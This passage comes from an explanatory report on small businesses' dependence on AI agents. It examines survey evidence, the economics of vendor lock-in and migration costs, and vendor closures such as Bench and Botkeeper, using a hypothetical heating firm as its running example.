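Fewer leaders had moved beyond pilots to wider use. The highest shares were for data analytics (27 percent), content generation (26 percent) and inventory management (24 percent). Data analytics and content generation can leave every action to a person. Only 69 percent of leaders were very or extremely confident that their leadership team agreed on what an AI agent is, so some may have been describing chatbots.

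The smaller companies in Upwork's sample are larger than most small businesses. According to Allen, about 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, which makes them too small for the group of 195. Upwork also drew its sample from professional services, healthcare, manufacturing, retail and technology, so a nine-person heating contractor would have been excluded by both size and trade. Owners in Chase's survey were more cautious about AI. Only 43 percent trusted it with important tasks, although 44 percent used it every day.

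Most of this evidence is older than the products now on sale. The Federal Reserve, Census supplement and Goldman Sachs surveys all ended by early February 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude for Small Business in May. The share of firms that let an agent book jobs or send invoices may have grown quickly since then, but none of the later surveys measures it separately.

### Being unable to work without it

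The survey questions that come closest to measuring dependence ask how important AI is to a firm. In a webinar on the Federal Reserve results, the Cleveland Fed (2026) reported that just over one in five AI users considered AI very important to producing their core goods and services. Another 42 percent called it somewhat important, and 37 percent said it was not important. About half of users were still experimenting, 44 percent had partly integrated AI into their processes, and 7 percent had fully integrated it.

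These figures are percentages of users. Converting them to percentages of all surveyed firms allows a comparison of light and heavy use within a single sample, since the same people answered both questions.

| Survey | Use AI at all | Heavier use, as a share of all firms surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | 18% | 8% use it in four or more functions |
| Cleveland Fed | 46% | 23% have integrated it partly or fully; 10% call it very important to core goods and services; 3% have integrated it fully |
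| Goldman Sachs | 76% | 14% have fully integrated it into core operations |

The fall is steep within each of the three surveys, including Goldman Sachs's, where the owners were unusually keen, so it can't result from comparing one survey's users with another's. However, full integration is more than four times as common in Goldman Sachs's sample as in the Federal Reserve's, and neither organisation gave owners a test for what "fully" means.

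Even the lowest of these figures is not a count of dependent firms, because heavy use alone doesn't make a firm dependent. The question about "core goods and services" could also miss a dependent firm. The heating firm's core service is repairing boilers, so the owner could truthfully answer "not important" even if nobody there could book a repair without the AI agent.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 2026 survey, 78 percent of AI users said that limiting their access to AI would slow their growth, and 75 percent said it would hurt their bottom line. The Chamber describes AI as "operationally important" on this basis. Slower growth is a much milder harm than a stoppage, though, and a firm that took an extra day to write each advert could reasonably say yes to both questions. The Chamber's 2025 survey asked about regulation, and 77 percent of users expected restrictions on the technology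 to have a negative effect, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). An owner who expects a new rule to raise costs may have no view on what would happen during an outage.

In the Federal Reserve questionnaire that covers AI, firms that had suffered losses in a natural disaster also reported whether they closed temporarily, for how long, what kinds of business they lost, and roughly how much it cost them. The AI section has no equivalent questions, though they would measure dependency better than the current ones. Asking AI users which work stopped the last time their tool failed, who took over, and how many hours passed before the work restarted would cover all three tests of dependency. Owners who had never had an outage could estimate how long their business would last without the tool.

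Nobody has yet asked small businesses how much work they have handed to AI, so the best evidence is indirect. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. If adding AI made no difference to how much a firm produces, losing it would be unlikely to bring the firm to a halt. The sample includes large companies, so the result may not hold for every small one.

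*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports AI-related job cuts in only 2 percent of firms, so in most businesses that use AI, the people who used to do the work are probably still there and could take it back if they still had the access, time and skill. The risk may be higher for a small group of heavy users, because the same paper finds that firms using AI in more functions were more likely to have reduced employment.

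New firms are an exception, but this doesn't show up in staffing figures. Of the firms that first appeared in JPMorganChase's records in 2025, 6.5 percent paid for an AI tool in their first month, compared with 1.2 percent in 2019. A heating firm that opens with an AI agent answering the phone and sending invoices has no office manager to lay off, and nobody who has done those jobs.

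## Vendor lock-in: what it costs to leave

For a small firm, most of the cost of leaving a vendor is staff time. Somebody has to copy records, rewrite instructions, reconnect programs and learn how the new product behaves. Suppose this takes the heating firm's office manager 60 hours. At $50 an hour, which covers wages and the other work that would have to wait, the move would cost $3,000.

The $3,000 matters even if the firm never moves, because it determines how far the vendor can raise its price before leaving becomes worthwhile.

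### Low prices first, higher prices later

A customer faces switching costs when it has made an investment in one seller that it would have to repeat for another (Klemperer, 2005, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*). Teaching an agent the firm's pricing rules is one such investment. The customer and the vendor usually agree on today's price but not next year's, so the vendor can charge more once the customer has made the investment. Because vendors expect this, they compete hard for new customers with introductory offers. Klemperer calls this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

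The size of the later increase depends on the cost of moving and on how far ahead the owner looks:

Largest monthly premium over a rival's price = cost of moving ÷ months the owner counts

If the move takes 60 hours and costs $3,000, and the owner counts one year of savings, the vendor can charge up to $250 a month more than a rival ($3,000 ÷ 12). If an agent cuts the move to 10 hours, the cost falls to $500 and the largest premium to about $42 a month. An owner who plans two years ahead would tolerate half the premium in each case. The formula leaves out interest and the risk that the move goes wrong, both of which would raise the premium.

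Suppose the firm pays $100 a month and the vendor doubles the price, while an equally good rival still charges $100. Staying would cost an extra $1,200 over the year. The firm would stay if moving cost $3,000, but leave if it cost $500.

The premium is an upper limit. The vendor may charge less because it doesn't know how many hours the move would take, and competition for new customers may have led it to return some of the money in advance. Klemperer writes that in the simplest models, the early bargain exactly compensates customers for the later high price. Full compensation would be hard here, because a vendor charging $100 a month can give away at most $1,200 in the first year unless it pays customers to sign up. If it expects to collect $3,000 later, it could offer the remaining $1,800 as free set-up help, spend it on advertising or keep it.

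A vendor that sets one price for everybody can't raise it for the heating firm alone. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) explains that the price has to be low enough to attract new customers and high enough to profit from existing ones. As a vendor's customer base grows, it gains more from a price rise and has less reason to seek new customers. In the model of two competing sellers in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988), the seller that already has customers typically concentrates on serving them and leaves new buyers to its rival. Switching costs can therefore encourage new vendors to enter. A newly founded heating firm would benefit from their low prices, while an established one would have to pay the cost of switching to get them.

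Customers who expect prices to rise once they are locked in may be less swayed by an early discount. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) presents a two-period model in which prices are lower in the first period than in the second. But buyers respond less to first-period prices, because they foresee that a seller with a large market share will charge more later.

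Theorists disagree about whether switching costs raise prices on average. Farrell and Klemperer think an increase is more likely than a decrease. Rhodes (2013) found that switching costs could raise or lower long-run prices, were more likely to raise them in the short run, and sometimes left consumers better off. Klemperer's 2005 survey found little convincing evidence from real markets, though a few laboratory experiments suggested that switching costs raise sellers' profits. The theory is therefore a good guide to when a vendor can charge more, but not to how much more the heating firm will pay.

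Lock-in can also reduce the quality of the service. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a business that buys an AI system, decides how closely to monitor it, and can recover part of any loss if it finds evidence of a fault. They divide the recoverable part by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the switching cost, because a vendor has less reason to compensate a customer who can't credibly threaten to leave. A customer who can recover less monitors less and finds less evidence of faults, so the vendor faces smaller expected penalties and does less to prevent harm. In their worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, lowering *s* from 9 to 1 reduces the chance of harm from 37 to 27 percent. Adding independent audits eliminates the harm in the same example, so easier switching is not the strongest remedy.

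### Why agents might be worse than other software

The argument that agents create unusually strong lock-in has three premises:

1. The agent accumulates information and settings particular to the firm.
2. The firm cannot easily move them to another vendor's product.
3. The vendor can profit from that difficulty.

Products now on sale support the claim about accumulation, since Claude for Small Business keeps both its set-up information and the owner's corrections. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that people who have used one AI system for years will find it hard to leave, because they would lose its tailored memory and have to teach a new system their preferences. That prediction concerns consumers, some of whom will have confided in a chatbot about their private lives. A heating firm has less to lose emotionally, but it could lose two years of corrections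 about landlords' discounts and difficult boilers.

How much information an agent accumulates depends on its task. An agent that matches card payments to invoices needs the invoice list and the bank feed, which the firm has elsewhere, while one that quotes for jobs needs to know far more about how the firm works. Either agent will hold very little at the end of its first month.

Pricing theory implies that a vendor profits from lock-in, but the vendor may also have a reason to make leaving easier. An owner who fears a price rise will teach the agent less, which makes the product less useful and harder to sell at a good price. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) analyses this problem for developers who build agents on another company's platform. In its model, developers invest more when they can take more of their work elsewhere, and the platform gains if the extra investment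 is worth more than the profit it gives up and the cost of managing transfers. The same reasoning could apply to small customers, although a vendor would gain less from the price rules one firm teaches its agent than from a developer's whole product.

The premise about moving is the hardest to assess, because the heating firm would have to move several different things.

### What the heating firm would have to move

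The customer list, calendar, invoices and ledger are mostly kept in programs the agent connects to. If the agent and the accounting program come from different companies, the firm can replace the agent and leave the ledger where it is. If one company sells both, the owner may have to move both or give up features that work only when the two are used together. Phone numbers can also make leaving harder, although a firm that only forwards calls from its existing number to Jobber's Receptionist can leave without telling every customer about a new number.

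The owner can copy a written instruction such as "offer same-day visits to customers without heat" into any product, but instructions built into a vendor's own system of triggers and steps are harder to reuse. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for programmers, whose agents are usually written for one software library and may need rewriting if that library changes or its makers abandon it. A small firm that bought a finished product has no code to rewrite, but it may have to rebuild its workflows by hand in the new vendor's menus.

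**Stored memory.** Products store what they have learned in different forms, and *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes the weakness of each. A complete history is long and uses up the model's working space. A search through past records can miss the right one. Notes are shorter, but the model writing them may leave out evidence, and a fixed set of fields can hold only the facts its designers planned for. If the old agent's note reads "landlords get a discount", the new agent has no record of which landlords or how much. The paper also cites earlier research in which simply handing one agent's memory to another sometimes made the second agent perform worse.

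Some products already let customers export and import memory, but the format one product exports may not match the format another accepts. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting agents to other programs, but it has no standard format for memory, according to *memorywire* (2026), which proposes one. A developer can pass a memory store through the protocol in about fifteen minutes, but the different types of memory become ordinary text, and the rules about who may use them are not transferred. For example, a vendor might store "the boiler is in the attic" as a fact about one customer and "never quote by phone" as a rule for all customers. The new product would receive both sentences without those labels.

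Exported memory can also be out of date. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* notes that a record of past tasks may no longer apply after the underlying model changes, or may help with one task and mislead on another. A workaround for an error that only the old model made would be useless in the new product and could cause another.

**Connectors and permissions.** The new vendor needs a connector for each of the firm's programs, and the owner has to sign in to each one and decide again what the agent may do. This is tedious, and mistakes are risky. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), which proposes a design for agents that can move between models and servers, warns that a move can put an agent in a less secure setting. For example, if the old product blocked the agent from sending email and the new one has no such option, the firm loses that safeguard.

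After a year, the office manager knows which mistakes the agent tends to make. For example, it may handle ordinary repairs well but get warranty jobs wrong, so the manager checks only the warranty jobs. A different model will make different mistakes, and the manager will have to check everything until the new pattern is clear. Exporting data from the old system doesn't shorten this period. The manager may also have to start over without changing vendors, if the vendor switches to another model.

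### What carries over from older software

Businesses faced lock-in long before agents, especially with cloud services and subscription software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites research on cloud computing that identified incompatible systems and proprietary interfaces as the two main causes. Both apply to the heating firm's connectors and stored memory.

Schieferdecker, a software engineering researcher in Berlin, distinguishes three levels of lock-in. An organisation can tie its programs to a platform, its computing to a provider, or its way of producing software to particular AI models and tools. She calls the last "software production lock-in" and argues that agents shift dependency from the finished program to the means of making and changing it. She writes about organisations that develop software, but the heating firm could end up in a similar position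 with its office work if it still has every invoice but has lost the set-up that produces them.

Large companies' experience is only a partial guide for small firms. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) draws on earlier studies of lock-in, including Opara-Martins and colleagues (2016), and describes companies that have spent heavily on installing systems such as SAP, training staff and reorganising themselves around the software. A nine-person firm with a monthly subscription has made no such investment. Klotz still expects vendors' AI features to deepen lock-in, because customers who leave would also lose personalisation and built-in assistants. He bases this on economic theory and an assessment of current tools. Neither he nor Schieferdecker measured what a small firm pays to leave.

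Klotz also discusses firms that build their own software with AI. They own the code and can take it elsewhere, but they depend on an AI company for the tools to maintain it. He considers this the looser form of dependence because several companies offer comparable tools. The Tennessee trucking compliance firm is in roughly this position after rebuilding its core system with Claude. Klotz adds that building is realistic only for firms with a minimum level of skill, which many small firms will lack.

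### The case that agents dissolve lock-in

Some economists expect AI to make leaving much easier. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) start from the observation that most customers stay with systems such as bank accounts, customer databases and payroll software because leaving is a nuisance. They would have to transfer old data, redirect regular payments, change settings, keep up with legal requirements and notify everyone they deal with.

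Catalini and colleagues argue that agents can take over the tasks involved in migration because each has a clear test of success, such as whether the data arrived or the payment went through. An agent could match the fields in the old system to those in the new one, transfer the data, test the connections, and run both systems side by side until the new one is stable. As the cost of this work approaches zero, so does the cost of switching. If the customer stayed only because of the work of migrating, they write, the lock-in "evaporates".

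Agents may also remove the need to choose between platforms. Catalini and colleagues point out that an agent can keep a user's information current on several platforms at once, so the user can add a new one before leaving the old. A heating firm could, in principle, use an agent to keep a second booking product up to date and move to it gradually.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, consider how many links a company must maintain between its programs. If every program has its own link to every other, *n* programs need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Five programs need ten, and adding a sixth means building five more. With a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol, each program connects once, so the sixth needs one new link. Replacing an agent takes much less work when its successor can use the existing connections.

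Klein and Wieczorek add that AI has made small programs cheap to write. A company that has spent almost nothing on a tool loses almost nothing by discarding it, so they conclude that companies can switch providers "instantly" and that vendors will have to keep competing on performance. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that sells infrastructure in this market. They support their model with a few anecdotes and leave the full test to future research.

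If these arguments are right, the second premise is false, and the vendor can charge the heating firm only about $42 a month more than a rival would.

### Which costs an agent can remove

Both papers make exceptions that cover much of what an agent accumulates. Catalini and colleagues say lock-in persists where a vendor holds context that the customer can't export, such as a history of interactions that improves the product, or where other parties refuse to move. In payroll, one of their examples, agents make it mechanically easier to change providers, but the old provider still has an advantage in its record of tax filings, its controls and its responsibility for correcting errors.

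Klein and Wieczorek's exceptions are harder to reconcile with instant switching. They write that leaving a main record system remains costly because the company has to migrate and reconcile its data, repair everything that depends on the system, and risk problems in an audit. They also argue that an agent specialising in one kind of work gains a lasting advantage from the emails, documents and chats it processes, because rivals can't copy what it learned from them. That advantage is the accumulated context in the first premise of the lock-in argument, described from the vendor's side.

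Their claims are compatible if they concern different arrangements. Klein and Wieczorek describe one in which the main records stay in a single system, and agents mostly read them and propose changes for approval. A company can then replace an agent without disturbing the records. The heating firm can do the same if its customer notes and price list are in its own files, but it is in a much worse position if they exist only in the agent's memory.

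The table divides the 60-hour move into parts, with invented hours for each. One column covers the case where an agent can speed up every part. The last covers the case where it helps with records, instructions and connectors but can't shorten the time it takes to rebuild memory or learn how a new model behaves.

| Part of the move | By hand | Agent speeds up everything | Agent cannot speed up memory or habits |
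|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 16 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Instructions | 8 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Stored memory | 14 hours | 3 hours | 14 hours |
| Connectors and permissions | 8 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Habits and checking | 14 hours | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Total | 60 hours | 10 hours | 33 hours |
| Cost at $50 an hour | $3,000 | $500 | $1,650 |
| Largest monthly premium over a year | $250 | $42 | $138 |

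In the last column, the agent nearly halves the cost of moving, but the firm would still pay double its $100 subscription for a year rather than leave. Agents can transfer data, so the dispute is more about how much of the cost comes from other parts of the move.

Checking could be a large part of the cost of leaving. Catalini and colleagues argue mainly that AI makes work cheap to do while people's time to verify it stays scarce, and this applies to migration too. Suppose an agent moves 400 customer records and the office manager compares a random 50 with the originals. At three minutes each, this takes two and a half hours. If all 50 are correct, the manager can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 21 of the 400 are wrong. That may be good enough for addresses. For a list of which customers have gas boilers under warranty, the manager might want to check all 400, which would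 take 20 hours, twice as long as the whole move in the most optimistic column.

The old vendor might also refuse to let an agent copy the records. Catalini and colleagues expect online platforms to restrict agents that act for users, and they think much will depend on whether the law treats such an agent as the user or as automated traffic. This doesn't matter if the vendor has a good export button. But if it shows records only on screen, a page at a time, blocking the new agent could slow the move considerably.

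### Switching models is not the same as switching vendors

Usage records show customers switching AI models in large numbers, at least at one layer. Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, studied the market after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and that is close to the best American ones. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) lists switching costs that protect the American companies: conversation history, specialised tool set-ups, connections and their credentials, and prompt collections tuned to one model.

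He supports this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which customers can use only through a provider's service, handled about 80 percent of the text on OpenRouter. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90 percent of their performance. Taboga concludes that users were paying for reliability, integration and not having to migrate. Some may have wanted the remaining 10 percent of performance, which can matter a lot in a task with many steps.

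More recent figures weaken the case that customers are locked in. The closed models of the four leading American companies fell from 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of January 2026 to 23 percent in a week of July. Their own traffic nearly tripled over those six months, so their share fell because other models grew faster, which doesn't show that existing users left. But Lindy, a start-up that sells AI agents, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Taboga concludes that switching costs slow such moves but don't prevent them.

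All this concerns the choice of model, which is usually the vendor's decision. OpenRouter exists to make changing models easy, and its customers are mostly developers. When a vendor changes models, a small customer keeps the same account, records and connectors, and may notice only that the agent words its emails differently. The OpenRouter data are therefore good evidence that a vendor can leave its model provider, but little evidence about whether the heating firm can leave its vendor. The vendor's ability to switch makes the product less likely to fail because of one model provider, but the firm's office manager may have to learn a new model's mistakes without having chosen the change.

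### What businesses report

Ramp, which provides payment cards and bill payment to businesses, analysed the spending of more than 70,000 US businesses in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). It lists "No vendor lock-in" among its findings because the heaviest AI users buy from several vendors. They combine models from more than one leading company with platforms that offer open models and with specialised products such as voice agents.

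The finding concerns the top 1 percent of firms by AI spending per employee, which spend $7,449 per employee a month. At that rate, the nine-person heating firm would spend about $67,000 a month, roughly four-fifths of its takings. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $11.38 per employee, which would be about $102 a month for a firm of nine. Most small firms that pay for AI buy only one service, so the top 1 percent's habits are a poor guide to theirs.

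Having several vendors also doesn't show that a firm can do without any one of them. If the heating firm buys a phone agent from one company and a bookkeeping agent from another, the bookkeeping agent still can't answer the phone. The firm would face a separate switching cost for each product, and the total might be higher because the owner would have two sets of instructions to maintain. To show that firms aren't locked in, Ramp would need evidence that they had moved the same task from one vendor to another, and data on how long the move took.

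A survey by Zapier comes closer to this because it asked about attempts to move. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) reports answers from 542 US executives and other decision-makers whose organisations pay for AI. Of these, 89 percent believed they could change vendors within four weeks, and 13 percent believed they could do it in a day. Two-thirds had already tried to move from one AI platform to another. Of those who had tried, 42 percent reported a smooth transition, and 58 percent said the move had failed or taken significantly more effort than they expected.

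Together, these answers mean that about 38 percent of all respondents had been through a difficult or failed move. Only 11 percent doubted that they could switch within a month, so at least 27 percent had had trouble moving and still thought a month would be enough. Some may have learned from the experience, and others may be overconfident. A move can also take more effort than expected and still be finished within a month.

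The survey has other limits. It groups failed moves with those that were only laborious, and it doesn't measure the extra effort in hours or dollars. Zapier's own software can switch between AI models, and Flanigan recommends it as the remedy throughout the article. Zapier calls the organisations "enterprises", and 47 percent of them have staff dedicated to evaluating and managing AI vendors, so they are probably much larger than the heating firm. A small firm has less to move, but it has no dedicated staff to do the work.

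When asked what would happen if their main AI vendor's service ended tomorrow, 47 percent of respondents said at least one key function would stop working properly, and another 27 percent said they relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. These answers are about a sudden loss of service, so they don't measure the cost of leaving a vendor.

### When an expensive move becomes a dangerous one

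A firm that overpays by $138 a month can keep operating, but if its agent stops working, the danger depends more on how long switching vendors takes than on how much it costs.

If the office manager can spare ten hours a week, the 60-hour move takes six weeks, the 33-hour move a little over three, and the 10-hour move one. Those times are acceptable while the old agent is still working, but far too long if it has stopped, because winter enquiries need an answer within a few hours.

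A sudden stop can also make the move harder. Catalini and colleagues' method depends on running the old and new systems side by side to catch errors, which is impossible once the old one has stopped. If the firm never exported the agent's memory, the manager will have to reconstruct it from old emails and invoices, which could take much longer than the 14 hours in the table.

The firm can start work again before it finishes the move. Connecting the new agent and giving it basic instructions takes 16 hours by hand, or about two days if the manager does nothing else. During those two days, the owner could answer the phone and work from a printed calendar. The manager could then restore the agent's memory, including the landlords' discounts, over the following weeks. This works only if the firm can still reach its customer list and calendar, which are the records it most needs to keep and also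 the easiest to copy in advance.

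## When the vendor closes, withdraws the service or changes the terms

Lock-in makes it more expensive for a firm to choose to leave a vendor. When a vendor ends a service, it also picks the date, and having to leave at a day's notice can badly hurt even a firm that could otherwise switch cheaply.

The harm depends on how much notice the vendor gives, whether the firm can still get its records afterwards, and how long the firm needs to rebuild the work elsewhere. If the vendor gives *n* days' notice, the work can wait *w* days and the rebuild takes *r* days, the work will be *r* − (*n* + *w*) days late. Suppose invoicing can wait a week and takes two weeks to set up again. Thirty days' notice is enough to avoid any delay, but after a sudden closure invoicing will be seven days late. If the firm also loses its price list and its record of unpaid invoices, the rebuild might take four weeks,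 which would make invoicing 21 days late.

### Bench

Bench, a Vancouver company, kept the books of small businesses using its own software and staff bookkeepers. It announced its closure on 27 December 2024 and took its platform offline the same day. One customer, quoted in GeekWire's *Follow-up* (2024), pointed out that businesses had four days left before they closed their books for the year. Bench advised customers to request a six-month extension from the US tax authority while they looked for another bookkeeper.

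Bench had advertised more than 35,000 US customers, but far fewer were active when it closed. The buyer estimated about 12,000, according to the law firm Goodmans, while Insolvency Insider Canada's *Bench Accounting, Inc. and 10Sheet Services Inc* gives about 10,000. One customer, Elizabeth MacBride, the owner of a small publishing company, told The Information that she could no longer access her business's loan statements and tax returns.

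When Bench shut down, customers lost their records as well as their bookkeeper because Bench kept the books in its own system. Sacra's investor research note *Bench Shutdown Exposes Data Portability Risk* contrasts Bench with rivals such as Pilot, which work inside QuickBooks Online, so customers who leave keep their ledger. *Cloud accounting software* (2025), from ICAEW, an accountants' institute in England, mentions a customer who had just paid Bench to move his records out of QuickBooks.

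Three days later, Employer.com, a San Francisco company that sells HR software, announced that it was acquiring Bench. It promised in *Employer.com announces acquisition of Bench Accounting* (2024) that customers would keep their bookkeepers and have full access to the platform. Customers could download their data from 30 December to 7 March, according to *What happened to Bench?* (2026), a chronology by Uplinq, a competitor.

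Despite the promise of full access, customers could not download anything or cancel until the primary account owner consented to a transfer of services and data, under the terms in Bench's *FAQs*. Employer.com would not finish the 2024 books of customers who cancelled, and it refused to refund them for services they had paid for before 30 December. It argued that it had bought only certain assets and was not liable for Bench's earlier obligations. It offered to finish prepaid work for customers who stayed.

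Some customers said it did not keep to this offer. One, who had two businesses, commented under Bramwell's (2024) article *Employer.com Set to Acquire Bench Accounting* that they had paid $2,566 for work Bench never completed. The customer wrote that the new owner asked on a call for about $1,000 per business to finish it, or about $3,800 per business for another year. The comment is unverified, but a complaint to the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that handles consumer complaints, also describes 2024 books that a customer had paid for and Bench had not finished. FinTech Weekly's *Bench Cuts Staff After Acquisition, While Workforce Remains on Rolling Contracts* reports late tax filings and similar billing complaints. Bench responded that it honoured all prepaid services, and that it had intended some customers to leave because its old prices made their accounts unprofitable.

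Customers who wanted money back from the original company had to claim it in the bankruptcy. By March 2025 Bench had about $5.1 million in assets and $51.5 million in liabilities, according to Park (2025), *Canadian Accounting Service Co. Hits Ch. 15 With Sale Plan*. Its assets covered about ten cents of each dollar owed, and secured lenders are usually paid before customers. A US court did not recognise the sale until 9 April, according to the document list in KSV Advisory's *Bench Accounting, Inc. and 10Sheet Services Inc*. The three days offline probably did less harm to most customers than the lost prepayments and the unfinished books in tax season.

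Bench had raised $113 million from investors, yet it closed in a day. An agent vendor that keeps the only copy of a customer's records could do the same damage if it closed. The case is weak evidence about whether AI agents are reliable, because Bench ran out of money and people did much of its bookkeeping. Its dependence on people also made it harder to restart, since the new owner had to rehire most of the workforce, whereas the buyer of an agent company may only have to keep the servers running.

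### Botkeeper

Botkeeper, an AI bookkeeping company that had raised nearly $90 million, went out of business. Its founder, Enrico Palmerino, claimed that its software could assign more than 80 percent of transactions to the right accounts, with 98 percent accuracy. The software relied mainly on an older generation of machine learning. A former employee told CFO Brew that, next to current AI, this was "kind of a butter knife to a steak knife" (*Why Botkeeper went out of business*, 2026).

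Botkeeper first served small businesses directly and later switched to accounting firms, according to Bacudo's *AI bookkeeping startup Botkeeper shuts after 11 years* (2026). In *AI Accounting, Built for Accounting Firms*, the company reported having more than 200 of these firms as customers, with over 5,000 business clients between them. A small business owner could therefore depend on Botkeeper without having heard of it.

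Palmerino announced the closure on 7 February 2026 in a letter quoted in *Botkeeper is Closing Its Doors* (Bramwell, 2026). Consolidation among Botkeeper's largest clients had cut its revenue, and its outlook had changed within weeks. Palmerino had spent several weeks looking for a buyer or a loan, but had not warned customers because the talks were confidential. Other vendors in trouble will have the same reason to stay silent, and will also fear that a warning would drive customers away and make closure certain. A vendor running out of money is therefore likely to give less notice than one that drops a product by choice.

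According to Double (2026), a competitor, Botkeeper advised customers to download their data by 20 February, 13 days after the announcement. The accounting firms still had their ledgers, because Botkeeper worked on top of QuickBooks Online and Xero. They stood to lose their notes, workflows and rules for categorising transactions, along with the software's labour savings.

That labour could be considerable. Botkeeper's figures work out to about 25 business clients per accounting firm. If each client has 500 transactions a month and the software handles 400 of them, a firm that took the work back would have 10,000 more to enter each month. At a minute each, that would take 167 hours, about one full-time employee's work, just before tax season. The owner of one of the 25 businesses could enter their own 400 in under seven hours a month.

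Palmerino told Accounting Today's *Botkeeper Infinite acquired by Xendoo, platform will live again* that Botkeeper's software had stayed on throughout to give customers time to adjust. On 3 March, Xendoo, an online bookkeeping company, announced that it had bought Botkeeper's AI platform, Infinite. Xendoo planned to honour prepaid software subscriptions, according to The Woodard Report's *Inside Xendoo’s Acquisition of Botkeeper’s Infinite* (2026), but it did not take over the human support that some firms had also bought. Palmerino helped some of those firms find professionals to replace that support.

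Many accounting firms had already left by then, according to *Botkeeper Alternatives* (Allikvee, 2026). Allikvee co-founded a company that sells software to accounting firms and gives no count, though Palmerino also acknowledged departures. These firms bore the cost of moving away from a service that kept working, since they could not have known in February that a buyer would appear in March. An announcement of closure can therefore be expensive for customers even if the closure never happens.

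Both companies showed some warning signs. The former Botkeeper employee recalled layoffs and a lower profile over the previous couple of years. A Bench bookkeeper wrote that the company had dismissed about 50 people a few weeks before it closed. An owner who follows the trade press might notice such signs. But plenty of companies lay people off and survive, so these signs are a better reason to save a copy of the records than to leave the vendor.

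### How much notice vendors give

Relay.app is a closer match for the heating firm's agent, since it sold AI agents that automated email and other office work. It announced its closure on 16 July 2026 and gave paying customers twice as much time as free users, according to *Relay.app Is Shutting Down* (2026) by Inbox Zero, which markets itself as an alternative. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also closed Spark, a tool for building small apps, that summer. Users had until 31 August to export their code if they wanted to keep editing it (GitHub, 2026).

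The table compares these deadlines. The last column shows how many hours a week the heating firm's office manager would have to work on a 60-hour move to finish it in time.

| Service | Announced | Deadline | Notice | Hours a week for a 60-hour move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 27 Dec 2024 | Same day | None | No time to move |
| Botkeeper | 7 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb, to download data | 13 days | 32 |
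| GitHub Spark | 4 Aug 2026 | 31 Aug, to export code | 27 days | 16 |
| Relay.app, free plan | 16 July 2026 | 15 Aug | 30 days | 14 |
| Relay.app, paid plan | 16 July 2026 | 14 Sept | 60 days | 7 |

A manager who can spare ten hours a week would finish in time only if the firm were a paying Relay customer. With 30 days' notice, the manager would have to put off other work, and with 13 days' notice the firm would probably need outside help. These closures drew attention from journalists or competitors, so they show the range of notice periods but not the average.

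A firm that builds its own software can face the same problem. PYMNTS's *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties* (2026) reports that three companies that let people without programming experience create apps with AI were shutting down in December 2026, and that customers had to move their apps elsewhere. An owner who had built a booking system on one of these services to avoid depending on a software vendor would still have had to replace a vendor.

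Sudden closures also happen outside AI. In May 2026, a customer of the corporate card provider Parker logged in and found that nothing on the dashboard worked, according to American Banker's *Corporate card fintech Parker shuts down without warning*. Parker filed for bankruptcy within days.

### Changes to a product that stays open

A product can also lose the model it runs on. On 30 July 2026, GitHub retired the service that supplied language models to Spark apps, and any feature that used it stopped working. The rest of each app continued to run. For example, a small firm's enquiry form built with Spark would still have collected customers' messages but would no longer have drafted replies.

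The model provider may withdraw its models for reasons unrelated to the product's users. OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it proposed to cut off its models in Cursor, a tool for programmers, on 12 November, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker two weeks earlier, and OpenAI's reason was the change of owner. The proposed date gave the vendor 76 days to prepare, but a small customer would have had that long only if it had heard about the dispute.

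When a vendor replaces one model with another, the product keeps its name, menus and saved instructions, but the new model may apply those instructions differently. Suppose the heating firm's instruction is to offer same-day visits to customers without heat, and a customer writes that the upstairs radiators are lukewarm. The old model books a visit for Thursday, while the new one treats lukewarm as no heat and sends a technician that afternoon. Both responses fit the instruction, but the same-day visit takes a technician off another job.

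Instructions written to correct the old model can also cause problems with its replacement. If the old model tended to send customers long lists of appointment times, the manager may have told it never to offer more than two. A replacement that follows instructions more literally might offer two times and, when the customer can make neither, reply that nothing else is available.

Switching to a more accurate model can let more mistakes reach customers. Suppose the old model got five jobs in every hundred wrong, all of them warranty jobs, so the manager checked every warranty job and caught all five. The new model gets only three wrong, but just one is a warranty job. If the manager still checks only warranty jobs, two mistakes reach customers where none did before.

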